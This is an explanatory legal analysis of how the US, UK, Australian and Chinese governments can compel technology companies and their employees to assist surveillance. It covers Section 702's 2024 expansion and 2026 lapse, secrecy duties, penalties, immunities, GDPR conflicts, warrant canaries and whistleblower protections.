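### A company that won, and the wider definition of 2024

The government lost a later case because it had sent a directive to a company for a service the law did not cover. The public version of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2022) hides the company's name and business, but the New York Times later reported that the company ran a data centre.

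At the time, a directive could go only to an "electronic communication service provider". The term covered telecommunications carriers, services that let users send or receive messages, companies offering remote storage or computing to the public, and any other "communication service provider" with access to communications. The government argued that the company belonged in the second or fourth group. Judge Rudolph Contreras examined the disputed service separately from the rest of the company's business and decided that it belonged in neither. He cited earlier decisions that a mobile phone lets its owner use a communication service but does not provide one.

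The government told Contreras that it needed the company's help to obtain "critical foreign intelligence". He replied that this need could not change the meaning of the statute, and that if the government wanted a broader power, "its recourse is with Congress". He modified the directive to exclude the disputed service but upheld the rest.

In April 2024 Congress expanded the law, as the government had wanted, to cover any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or that may be used to do so. A company can now be covered even if it doesn't provide a communication service or have access to the messages themselves. Congress exempted businesses that serve primarily as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants, but a firm that maintains servers in an office building could be covered.

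Senator Ron Wyden, a longstanding critic of the programme, warned that the government could now compel almost anyone who installs or repairs communications equipment to help. The Justice Department promised to use the new category only for the type of provider involved in the 2022 case. That promise may have restrained officials so far, but the statute contains no such limit. One of the bills before Congress in 2026, S. 3893, would narrow the definition, according to the Congressional Research Service.

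### Whether Section 702 is still in force

The 2024 law was due to expire in April 2026. Congress passed two short extensions, the first to 30 April, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported. Members disagreed mainly about whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications, which is a separate issue from what a provider can be made to do.

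On 29 April the House voted 235–191 to renew Section 702 until April 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 52–47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The House then rejected a temporary extension 218–198. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) attributes that defeat partly to Democrats' objections to Bill Pulte, the president's choice for acting intelligence director. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

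Collection has continued all the same, because the law preserves existing authorisations and directives until they expire, along with providers' protection from lawsuits for obeying them. The FISA Court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, so the programme can run until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). The Brennan Center campaigns for a warrant requirement and so had reason to play down the effects of a lapse, but the Congressional Research Service reads the law the same way.

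Before the lapse, some carriers had suggested they might stop cooperating. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, predicted "high-stakes litigation" and a real possibility that collection would stop for a time, as Shutt reported in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. A company that stopped would be in a weak position after Yahoo's defeat and would risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). By autumn, the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, was telling Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, though he still wanted the law renewed so that companies would not refuse to cooperate.

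Defense One (2026) raised the harder question of whether agencies can add targets under the old certifications. Under the directive in the 2022 case, the government would identify selectors "from time to time", which suggests that agencies can add them. A company that received no directive before the lapse would probably have a better argument, since the transition rules clearly preserve old directives but are less clear about new ones.

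Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters were trying in November 2026 to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill. Congress had not settled the renewal by 18 November, and Section 702 was still lapsed in early December.

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally have to return to individual FISA orders once the certifications expire. To get each order, it must show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. These orders can also require "technical assistance" from carriers, landlords and other specified people. The end of Section 702 would make it harder to justify surveillance of each target, but the government could still compel companies to help.

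### Whether a provider can be made to write new code in secret

No public ruling settles whether an intelligence order can require a provider to write new software and conceal it. The wording of Section 702 favours the government, since it requires "all" necessary assistance and makes no exception for engineering work. A provider could cite Orenstein's refusal and point out that the telephone company in 1977 only had to use familiar equipment. But those cases concerned the All Writs Act, which judges use to fill gaps left by Congress, whereas Section 702 expressly requires assistance. The 2022 decision may be more useful to a provider, because Contreras kept to the text even when the government insisted that it needed the help.

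A firmer limit is that the assistance must be necessary to acquire foreign intelligence from the communications of permitted targets. Software that copies a target's messages could meet that test, but a change meant to influence what a product tells its users would not, unless it also served to collect their communications.

In written answers to Senator Ron Wyden in 2017, intelligence officials said the government had not asked the FISA Court to compel a provider to alter its encryption under Section 702. They did not rule out doing so, and their answer did not cover changes that companies had made without resisting. Yahoo, for example, reportedly built a secret email scanner in 2015 to comply with a classified order.

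The court's published decisions reveal little about newer methods. In 2021 it approved FBI searches using a technique that the government had not previously proposed under FISA, according to ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection*. The court had appointed outside lawyers to help it consider the new issue, but the published opinion omits the details of the technique. According to a case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court also took months longer than usual to review the 2021 Section 702 certifications, partly because it wanted more information about a technique the National Security Agency had proposed. Neither account shows whether a company had to write code.

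## Whether an employee can be ordered to act without the employer knowing

A company can carry out a compulsion order only through its staff. An engineer who is handed an order by an official may be receiving it on the company's behalf. A law could also bind the engineer personally, and perhaps stop her from telling her employer. In other cases, managers may know about an order and keep it from most of their engineers.

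Developers have worried most about secret orders that an employee must carry out without telling the employer, especially since Australia passed its technical assistance law in 2018. Notices under that law probably do not allow this, although its wording leaves some doubt. Other powers in Australia, Britain, the United States and China can bind individuals, but most of them concern access to data rather than changes to a product.

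### Why Australian developers feared secret orders

An Australian notice can go only to a "designated communications provider". The Parliament of Australia's *Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act 2018* (2018) added the definition to the Telecommunications Act as section 317C. Its table has fifteen items, each describing a "person" who does a certain kind of business. Item 6 covers a person who "develops, supplies or updates" software that people use, or are likely to use, with an electronic service that has at least one end-user in Australia.

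In Australian statutes, "person" ordinarily includes companies and individuals. A programmer employed on a messaging app develops software in the everyday sense, so she appears to fit item 6. Developers concluded that the police could give a junior engineer a notice, forbid her to mention it, and have her add a weakness to her employer's product. In 2019 the Australian magazine Information Age described a fear that the law would turn employees into "sleeper agents".

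Even if this fear was mistaken, it could harm Australian developers, because foreign companies might avoid hiring them. After the law passed, the Canadian password-manager company 1Password wrote that it did not yet know whether it should more closely monitor staff subject to Australian law. The Home Affairs Department acknowledged industry advice that perceptions of the law had had a "material impact" on the Australian market and on companies' ability to compete abroad.

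### The Home Affairs Department's answer

The Department of Home Affairs rejects this reading. Its leaflet for companies, *The Assistance and Access Act*, says that agencies cannot seek assistance from individual employees and must direct their requests to the company. The department made the same point in a submission to a parliamentary review, which Information Age quoted. An agency may hand or send a notice to an employee, but the company is the one being served, and the employee "can and should" discuss the notice with her employer to act on it.

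The Department of Home Affairs also tells agencies whom to approach. Large companies often have a team that deals with government requests, and agencies should start there. If the best contact is an individual, the agency must make clear early on that it wants the organisation's help and is treating that person as the organisation's representative.

The department relies on section 317ZF(3)(a), an exception to the non-disclosure duty that lets people share information to administer or carry out a notice. If the police email a notice to the engineer who runs a storage system, she can forward it to the company's lawyers and bring in the colleagues needed to do the work.

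Its guide also advises providers to be sceptical of a demand for help if the agency has not consulted them first, and to contact the agency directly to check that the demand is genuine. An employee who follows this advice will probably soon tell the company's lawyers, because they are better placed to make the check.

### How far that answer rests on the law

The department acknowledges that its guide is not legal advice, and a court would not have to follow it. A judge would start with the Act, which can be used to argue either side.

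Several provisions treat the employee and the provider as different people. The definition of a "contracted service provider" (an outside contractor who works for a provider) excludes the provider's own employees. The immunity for voluntary requests protects the provider and, separately, "an officer, employee or agent of the provider". If every employed programmer were already a provider, the separate mention would be largely unnecessary. Some of the acts on the Australian list also make little sense for an employee. For example, a notice can require changes to a service the provider supplies, but an engineer does not supply the service herself.

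The case against the department comes mainly from the table in section 317C. Items 14 and 15, which cover data-processing devices and installable software, apply only to a "constitutional corporation", broadly a foreign, trading or financial company. Parliament could have limited item 6 to companies in the same way but did not. Item 12 excludes people who install or maintain equipment as its end-users, but no item similarly excludes people acting as employees.

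This wording has innocent explanations. The word "person" allows an agency to give a notice to a freelancer who writes and sells an app without a company. The narrower wording of items 14 and 15 probably reflects the Australian constitution, which gives the federal Parliament power over telecommunications and certain corporations but no general power over people who write software.

The department's reading is therefore better, and it has a basis in law as well as policy. But the department goes further than the Act when it says agencies "cannot" approach employees as individuals, because the Act does not directly rule this out. The instructions on how to contact staff are only policy, and the department could rewrite them without asking Parliament.

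It is also unclear whether the exception for sharing information always lets an employee tell the employer. Telling the employer is plainly part of carrying out the notice if the work needs the company's cooperation, but if one engineer could do the work alone, an agency might argue that nobody else needed to know. Patrick Fair, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, told Information Age that employers should not order staff to disclose everything about a notice, because the notice might be connected with counter-terrorism measures that forbid any disclosure. He suggested that employers tell staff in advance whom to contact, such as the company's general counsel.

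An employee who is unsure can at least talk to a lawyer, because the Act allows disclosure for legal advice. The department says the employee can also complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman or the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, the two bodies that oversee the scheme.

A notice to an employee would also fit badly with the conditions for issuing one. An agency must weigh the provider's legitimate interests, including its ability to trade and its reputation. If the engineer counted as the provider, the agency would have to weigh her interests, but it might not consult the company whose product was about to change. Parliament seems unlikely to have intended this.

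### The amendment that two reviews recommended

Renwick, the monitor who reviewed the scheme in 2020, also wanted to remove the doubt about employees. Recommendation 11 of his report, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *The Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Report No. 9* (2020), would have excluded a provider's employees from the definition of a provider. Individuals would have counted as providers only as far as needed to cover sole traders.

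The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security took up the idea in its *Review of the amendments made by the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment* (2021). It recommended amending section 317C to "clarify" that employees are not providers, as quoted in Techdirt's *Australian Government Reviews Its Encryption-Breaking Law, Says It's Cool And Good*. The word "clarify" suggests that the committee did not think the law clearly allowed orders to employees, but it still wanted Parliament to settle the question.

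Parliament does not appear to have made the change. Section 317C was still in the Act in March 2025 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), though that alone does not prove its wording stayed the same. The amendment would have changed little for the government if agencies were already following the department's instructions, so it is hard to see why it should be controversial.

### Australian powers that do bind individuals

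Some Australian orders can go to an employee personally, though the debate about notices has drawn attention away from them. When the police have a search warrant, section 3LA of the Crimes Act lets them ask a magistrate for an assistance order. The order compels a named person to help them get into a computer, copy its data or make the data readable. It can bind people including an employee of the computer's owner and anyone who has been the system's administrator, if they know how the computer works or how its data is protected.

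Suppose the police search a company's office and find an encrypted server. They can obtain an order requiring the system administrator to unlock it, and she can go to prison if she refuses. The section does not itself forbid her to tell her employer, who will usually know anyway if the search is open. The order helps the police read what is on the server but does not let them make her redesign the company's product.

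The 2018 Act expanded these orders and raised the penalties for disobeying them. It also created a similar power for ASIO, under which the Attorney-General can compel a person to help it access data on a computer or storage device. Critics asked Renwick whether a person who may not leave until she has finished the job is effectively in detention. ASIO denied it, and Renwick accepted the agencies' assurances, but he recommended that the law state that an assistance order does not authorise detention.

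In 2021 the parliamentary committee examined a bill to give the police new hacking powers, which came with their own compulsory assistance orders. According to the news report *PJCIS asks for Australia's 'hacking' Bill to gain judicial oversight and sunset*, the committee wanted to stop the two federal agencies from seeking a non-emergency order against an individual employee of a company unless absolutely necessary. The committee evidently thought that such orders could be aimed at employees, and that investigators should normally go to the company first.

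Under section 21A of the ASIO Act, the head of ASIO can also ask a person or company to "engage in conduct" that assists the agency voluntarily, and whoever agrees ordinarily receives immunity from civil suits. ASIO could presumably ask an engineer to do something without her employer's knowledge. She could refuse. If she agreed and her employer sued her for breach of contract, the immunity might protect her.

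Renwick thought "conduct" was too broad and recommended limiting these requests to narrower kinds of help, mainly with documents. He also wanted the law to stop ASIO using them to avoid the safeguards on technical assistance requests. This power is probably the more serious Australian one for an employer worried about what its staff might secretly do for the authorities, because it does not depend on stretching the meaning of "provider".

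### Employees under British and American law

A British technical capability notice goes to a telecommunications operator, and an employee does not become an operator just by working for one. The duty not to disclose a notice does bind employees personally, however. Read literally, it applies even between colleagues, so an engineer who knows about a notice may need the Home Secretary's permission to tell a coworker. The duty can therefore keep most of the staff from learning about a notice, but the company itself will have received it.

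An older British law, Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, comes closer to a secret personal order. It allows the authorities to require a person who holds an encryption key to make lawfully obtained material readable, or in some cases to hand over the key. If both a company and its employee have the key, section 49 normally directs the notice to a senior officer of the company, or to the most senior employee available, unless special circumstances mean that this would defeat the purpose of the notice.

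The exception presumably exists for cases where the directors are under suspicion. Investigators who had seized a company's encrypted accounts could then order a technician to decrypt them and to keep the notice secret, even from her employer. The power only covers making protected information readable, but a key can unlock far more than one set of files, as in the case of Lavabit, whose key could have exposed the communications of all its customers.

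Section 702, an American surveillance law, defines an "electronic communication service provider" to include a provider's officers, employees and agents, and the 2024 amendments added "custodian" to that list. Taken literally, this would let the government address a Section 702 directive to a single engineer. No public case shows that it has done so. Congress may only have wanted to stop companies from escaping a directive by claiming that it had gone to the wrong person.

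Even a directive to an engineer would not necessarily require her to deceive her employer. Section 702 requires secrecy but does not specify who inside a company may know about the surveillance. The statute on the FBI's national security letters is clearer. A gag order under that law binds the provider's staff but allows them to tell a lawyer and anyone whose help they need to comply.

### Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law

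Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. An employee who is a Chinese citizen therefore has a duty separate from her employer's, and the article contains no exception allowing her to tell her employer.

Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to call on organisations and citizens for necessary help. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean "request" or "demand". Even if it means "request", declining may not be safe, because another provision lets the authorities detain a person for up to fifteen days for obstructing intelligence work, with criminal prosecution in serious cases.

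In 2018 Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, gave American regulators a declaration in which two lawyers from the Beijing firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law does not authorise the government to make manufacturers plant backdoors or listening devices in their equipment. China's foreign ministry has also pointed to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect the rights of individuals and organisations. On this narrow reading, Article 7 states a general civic duty, and an agency needs a more specific legal power to make any particular demand.

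Foreign governments have generally read the law more broadly. In January 2020 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the Chinese state could use it to order Huawei to act against British interests. The American government has given businesses similar warnings. Mannheimer Swartling, a Swedish law firm, concluded in 2019 that the law's duties could apply to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups and to Chinese citizens living abroad.

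Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, criticised the Zhong Lun declaration for focusing on what the statutes authorise. He thought the more important question was whether a company could realistically refuse an instruction from the Chinese state, whatever its legal basis. His criticism seems right, because an engineer in Shanghai is unlikely to challenge a security officer in court over the meaning of "in accordance with the law", and a narrow reading of the statutes protects her only if someone independent can enforce it.

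Even on the broad reading, Article 7 does not show that any particular person has received a demand, let alone obeyed one. China also has little practical power over a citizen who lives abroad and has no family or property in China. An employer who treated every Chinese engineer as a likely agent would be relying on nationality instead of evidence of what each had done.

### China's rule on reporting software flaws

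China also requires companies to report security flaws in their software or network equipment to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Until a flaw is public, people who know the details may not give them to anyone abroad except the product's maker. These regulations took effect in September 2021.

An unrepaired flaw can serve the same purpose as a backdoor. The state learns of an existing weakness before most customers can protect themselves, so the company does not have to add one. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including one linked to China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese hackers' increased use of previously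 unknown flaws. That is plausible, although the increase could have other causes.

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in software around the world. He followed normal practice among security researchers and reported it to the organisation that maintains the program, the American Apache Software Foundation. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. The suspension gave Chinese companies a strong reason to make sure that engineers tell their managers about the flaws they find, whereas a secret order to an employee would require him to keep his managers uninformed.

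### Orders that managers keep from their engineers

A company can usually comply with a secret order without telling most of its staff. The Australian exception allows employees to discuss a notice as needed to carry it out, but it does not require managers to tell everyone whose work the notice affects. The Home Affairs Department advises companies using outside contractors to tell each party only what it needs to know.

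Managers can also divide the work so that few people understand its purpose. One engineer might write a tool that copies messages matching a list, believing it is a spam filter, and another might connect it to a storage system. Only a lawyer and a senior manager would know who receives the copies. This is a more practical way to hide a change than recruiting one reluctant engineer, because nobody has to break a rule or act alone.

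The weak point in keeping such an order secret is the company's own security staff, who look for unexplained software and unusual flows of data. If managers do not tell them about the change, they may find it and take it for a break-in, as Yahoo's security team reportedly did with the company's email scanner. Telling them means more people know the secret, and some may object or resign.

### What one employee could do alone

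An engineer who received a secret personal order would often be unable to carry it out. Large software companies usually store their code in a shared system that records who changed each line and when. An engineer submits a change, and at least one colleague reviews it before the system accepts it. Automated programs then test and assemble the new version. The key that signs the finished update is normally under separate control, so the engineer who wrote the code cannot release the update herself.

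To get around this, she would have to disguise the weakness as an ordinary mistake, persuade a colleague to approve it without looking closely, or obtain access that her job does not give her. Obtaining that access would likely appear in the company's logs, the automatic records of who opened which system. A colleague rewriting that part of the program might also remove the weakness, and she could not explain why it had to stay.

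These difficulties also matter legally in Australia, where the Home Affairs Department interprets the requirement of technical feasibility to mean that the provider must be able to give the help. Even if an employee did count as a provider, an order to change a system she has no permission to change could hardly meet this test. The objection is weaker at a small company, where one person may write, approve and publish the software, and for an administrator whose job gives her access to everything.

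Her employment contract is another obstacle, because it will usually forbid her to install unauthorised code or disclose customers' data. Fair advised that an employee who has to choose between her contract and a valid legal demand must obey the law, but she can hardly judge without help whether the demand is valid. The Australian immunity for employees who assist with a voluntary request also depends on the provider acting on that request. An engineer who acts without her employer's knowledge could therefore lose this protection, unless a court accepted that she was herself a provider.

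Michael Swinson, a partner at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, advised that companies likely to receive a notice should set up a procedure in advance. Staff who know which lawyer to call are less likely to obey a false order or mishandle a real one.

### Covert recruitment at Twitter

A state can offer an employee money or threaten her family to get her to act without her employer's knowledge, even if no law lets it order her to. Saudi Arabia's use of two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015 shows how much one employee can do for a state that wants to read data.

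Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with media figures in the Middle East. According to American prosecutors, a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch and at least $300,000, and he looked up private information about critics of the Saudi government. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep the site running, looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts in about six months. His job did not require this data, but Twitter's systems gave him access to it. The data included email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which could help identify anonymous users.

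The Saudi police had also sent Twitter emergency requests for data on at least 33 of those accounts. Twitter's staff could examine and refuse such requests, but Alzabarah's secret searches gave the Saudi government a way around that check.

Western intelligence officials warned Twitter about Alzabarah in late 2015, according to the New York Times. The company confronted him and put him on leave in December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. A jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, among other offences.

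Neither man had to alter Twitter's software, so code review would not have stopped them. Stricter limits on who could open users' records might have stopped them, as might an alarm when an engineer with no reason to look at individual accounts opened thousands of them. Such controls work the same way whether the employee is a paid spy or is obeying a lawful order she believes she must keep secret.

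## Secrecy, penalties and legal protection

An engineer who reveals a secret order faces very different consequences in Britain, Australia and the United States. In Australia, she could go to prison for up to five years. In Britain, revealing a technical capability notice is not in itself a crime, and the government's remedy is to seek an injunction. In the United States, revealing one of the FBI's national security letters can also lead to up to five years in prison, but only if the person meant to obstruct an investigation or a court case.

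Those letters demand only records, but they are a useful comparison for the British and Australian notices because American courts have examined the letters' gag orders more closely than any other secrecy rule.

### The three countries compared

The British entries below come mainly from section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, and the Australian ones from Part 15 of the *Telecommunications Act 1997*. In the U.S. Code, the gag for the American letters is in *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, and the rules on challenges are in *Judicial review of requests for information*.

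| | British technical capability notice | Australian assistance or capability notice | American national security letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must stay silent | The company and anyone working for its business | The provider, its contractors and the employees of both | The provider and its officers, employees and agents, if the FBI certifies a risk of harm |
| Lawyers | With the Home Secretary's permission | Allowed, for legal advice | Allowed, for legal advice |
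| Colleagues needed to comply | With permission | Allowed | Allowed |
| Oversight bodies | Investigatory Powers Commissioner without permission, others with it | Ombudsman or Inspector-General | With the FBI's permission |
| Other governments | With permission | No general exception, but the issuer can authorise disclosure | With the FBI's permission |
| Penalty for disclosure | Injunction, then contempt of court | Up to five years in prison | Up to five years in prison, if there was intent to obstruct |
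| Penalty for refusal | Injunction, then contempt of court | Up to A$17.3 million for a company | Court order, then contempt of court |
| Immunity for complying | None stated in section 253 | Civil claims and certain computer offences | Lawsuits over the records supplied |
| Where to challenge it | Review by the Home Secretary; Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Federal Court or High Court | Federal district court |

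Australian statutes set fines in penalty units so that the government can raise them all at once. A unit has been worth A$364 since 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026). The maximum fine for a company is 47,619 units, or A$17,333,316, up from about A$10 million when the scheme began. An individual who counts as a provider can be fined up to 238 units, or A$86,632. These figures do not apply to telephone and internet carriers, which have their own compliance section in the Act.

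Section 702 also requires secrecy, but the penalties for disclosure come from other laws. For example, revealing classified information about communications intelligence can bring up to ten years in prison.

### Prison in Australia, an injunction in Britain

The Australian offence, in section 317ZF, does not require prosecutors to show that the disclosure harmed anyone or that the person intended harm. It also covers disclosures about voluntary requests, so an engineer could go to prison for revealing that her employer gave help it was free to refuse.

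When Parliament passed the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the enforcement clause for British notices, section 255, covered only the duty to comply. The 2024 amendments extended it to the duty of silence and to the freeze on changes during a review. The government can now ask a court to stop a planned disclosure, and anyone who defies the court risks up to two years in prison for contempt. An engineer who tells a newspaper about a notice before the government gets to court breaches her statutory duty, but section 255 does not make that an offence.

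The risk is greater once a company receives a warrant. Revealing an interception warrant is a crime in Britain, with a maximum sentence of five years, and a company that knowingly fails to carry one out also commits an offence. The milder British rules therefore protect a person who reveals that her company has built a means of access, but not one who reveals that investigators have used it against a particular customer.

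British law is stricter than American or Australian law about whom a company may consult. The American and Australian laws let a company seek legal advice without permission, whereas the British *Notices regime code of practice* lists a lawyer consulted about legal proceedings among the people a company may tell with permission. The list also includes contractors who help carry out the notice, other operators whose systems it affects and, in exceptional circumstances, regulators. English courts treat access to a lawyer as a basic right and might well interpret the duty of secrecy more narrowly. Until a court does so, the Home Secretary has some control over who can advise a company on resisting a notice.

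### The gag on national security letters

A national security letter carries a gag only if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. Any lawyers or colleagues the recipient is allowed to tell must also keep the secret. The FBI can ask for the colleagues' names but not the lawyers'.

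A recipient that objects to the gag can go to court or notify the government. The government then has 30 days to ask a judge for an order keeping the gag, and the recipient must stay silent in the meantime. The judge must grant the order if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms. If the government asks, the judge must also read its evidence without showing it to the recipient.

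The original law banned disclosure to "any person", with no exception for lawyers and no stated way to challenge the ban. In 2004 a federal court in New York held that the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and a Connecticut court ruled against it in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). Congress added exceptions and court review in 2006. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York decided that these changes were not enough, because the recipient had to start the case. It required the government to go to court whenever a recipient objected.

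In 2013 a district judge in California went further and barred the FBI from issuing the letters, though she suspended her order during the appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* (2014) notes that a presidential review group also wanted a judge to approve each letter in advance. Congress did not adopt that proposal, but it wrote the 30-day procedure into law in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. In 2017 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the revised gag.

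The 2015 Act also made the Justice Department adopt procedures for reviewing gags. The FBI must review a gag three years after the investigation opens and again when it closes, and must lift the gag if the legal grounds no longer exist. If an investigation lasts ten years, the two reviews can be seven years apart.

Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, brought the 2004 case. The FBI dropped its demand for his customer's records in 2006, but he could not reveal everything it had asked for until late 2015. Few recipients have fought for that long. In 2019 the New York Times described records of about 750 letters whose gags the FBI had lifted. The FBI had issued roughly half a million letters since 2001.

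### What immunity covers

If a provider secretly copies a customer's files, the Australian immunity blocks her from suing the provider or its staff for breach of contract or privacy. American law blocks lawsuits over information a provider supplies in accordance with a national security letter or a Section 702 directive. A provider that hands over more than the order requires may lose this protection.

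Congress has also granted companies immunity retroactively. AT&T customers sued the company in 2006 for helping the National Security Agency with warrantless surveillance. In 2008 Congress passed a law that ended such cases if the Attorney General certified that the company had acted on official assurances, and an appeals court upheld the law in 2011. A company deciding whether to obey a doubtful order can therefore hope for later protection but cannot count on it.

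In Britain, whatever a national security notice requires is lawful, but section 253 contains no equivalent rule for technical capability notices (*Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*). A warrant makes the interception itself lawful, but the company may have weakened its product months before the warrant arrives. If a hacker then used the weakness to steal a customer's files, the company would have to argue that it cannot be liable for doing what a statute required. English courts would probably accept that argument, although the Act could have made it unnecessary.

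These immunities do not bind foreign courts. A French court, for example, would apply French and European law even if the Australian Parliament had barred Australian courts from awarding damages.

### When a notice conflicts with European data-protection law

Suppose an Australian cloud company keeps a French customer's files in Dublin. Police in Sydney obtain a warrant and give the company a technical assistance notice that requires it to switch off the customer's security alerts and copy his files to Australia.

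The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the transfer. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order to transfer personal data has legal force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The regulation accepts other grounds for a transfer, but a secret Australian investigation may not fit any of them. An unlawful transfer can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €80 million, far more than the Australian penalty for refusing. The customer could also claim compensation.

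Under Australian law, the company has a defence against the fine for refusal if the notice requires an act in a foreign country that would break that country's law. The files are in Dublin, but an engineer could copy them from Sydney, and the Act does not clearly settle whether that counts as an act in a foreign country.

The secrecy rule makes the problem worse. If Ireland's data-protection regulator asked why the files left the country, the company would need permission from the agency that issued the notice before answering, because section 317ZF has no exception for foreign regulators.

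British law has no similar defence. Under the *Notices regime code of practice*, companies should raise any conflict with foreign law during the consultation. They can do this only if they notice the conflict in time and can find out how the foreign law applies without revealing why they are asking.

The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that let each side's investigators request data directly from the other's companies. These agreements remove some conflicts about disclosing data, but they do not settle whether a company must redesign its product, because American law bars such agreements from requiring companies to be able to decrypt data.

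### Transparency reports and warrant canaries

Many technology companies publish transparency reports, which count the government demands they have received. The 2015 Act allows recipients of national security letters to disclose the extent to which they have had to comply, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*. Companies can choose among several reporting formats, all of which use ranges instead of exact numbers. The format with the narrowest ranges combines all national security letters and FISA orders for a year and reports the total in bands of 100, so a company that received one demand and a company that received 99 would both publish "0–99".

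The more detailed formats have a longer delay for new products. A company that receives its first FISA order for a product must wait 540 days before including the order in its figures. A new service could therefore be popular for well over a year before its users had even this limited evidence of government interest in it.

Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exactly how many national security demands it had received from the US government. It lost in 2023, when a federal appeals court accepted that exact figures could help foreign adversaries work out which services the government watched. The judges relied partly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see.

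In Australia, a provider may publish the exact total of notices or requests it received over a period of at least six months, but may not break the total down by agency. British regulations let operators publish the number of warrants as ranges, but a company needs permission to reveal that it has received a capability notice.

Some companies try to get around such limits with a warrant canary, a regularly published statement that the company has never received a certain kind of secret order. The company removes the statement when an order arrives, and readers are meant to infer that it received one. Reddit stated in its transparency report for 2014 that it had never received a national security letter, but left this out of its next report. Its chief executive told users that lawyers had advised him not to comment either way.

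No American court has clearly decided whether warrant canaries are legal. A company can argue that the government may forbid it to speak but cannot force it to publish a falsehood, which the First Amendment would rarely allow. The government can reply that deleting a sentence to reveal an order still discloses the order. The company's argument is stronger if the statement is dated and the company does not publish the next one, because it then never has to take anything down.

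The argument is weaker in Britain, where Parliament can limit free speech more easily and a judge could order a company to leave its statement in place. Australian law explicitly protects information about the "existence or non-existence" of a notice, so a company may commit an offence by stating that it has never received one. However, the exception for totals might allow it to report a total of zero.

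Canaries are also hard to interpret. Apple stated in its first transparency report, in 2013, that it had never received an order under a particular surveillance law. The sentence was missing from its next reports, but the government had changed the reporting rules in the meantime, which could explain the omission. Even a reliable canary shows users only that the company has received some order, not whether it handed over one account or changed the product for everyone.

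### If an employee thinks an order is unlawful

An employee who doubts an order should usually start with the company's lawyers, who may already know about it. In Britain, she may need permission to consult her own lawyer. She doesn't need permission to go to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, because the 2016 Act protects anyone who gives him information for his oversight work, even if another rule would forbid the disclosure.

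Going to the press is far riskier, and whistleblower laws give limited help. In Britain, a worker ordinarily loses whistleblower protection if the disclosure is a crime. Revealing a capability notice breaches only a civil duty, so she might keep the protection if she reasonably believed the information was true and had good reason to go outside official channels. It would protect her from dismissal and mistreatment at work, but not from an injunction. She might also commit an offence under the Official Secrets Act, which has no public-interest defence.

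Australia's section 317ZF has no exception for journalists. Australian company law does protect some employees who report wrongdoing to a journalist or a member of parliament, normally after they have told a regulator and waited 90 days. Whether this protection would cover revealing a notice is untested, and an employee who wrongly relied on it could go to prison.

In the United States, the main whistleblower laws on intelligence matters cover government employees and contractors, but generally not engineers at ordinary technology companies. No federal whistleblower law protects people who give classified information to the press. The penalty clause published by govinfo requires "intent to obstruct", so an engineer who revealed a national security letter to start a public debate could argue that she had no such intent. Prosecutors could answer that she knew the suspect would see the news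 too. Some newer laws protect the staff of AI companies, but they concern safety risks more than secret orders.

### The arguments for and against secrecy

The British government keeps the recipients of notices secret because criminals who knew which companies had received one might switch to other companies' services. It also wants to protect the recipients' commercial interests, according to the code. The first concern is serious while investigators are watching a suspect, because he can quickly install a different messaging app if he learns that his current one can intercept calls. Even the number of orders a service has received may help him, since a rise from zero suggests that the service is no longer safe to use.

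The concern about commercial interests is less persuasive. A company may lose customers when they learn that it has weakened their security, but customers could reasonably want to know this before choosing the company.

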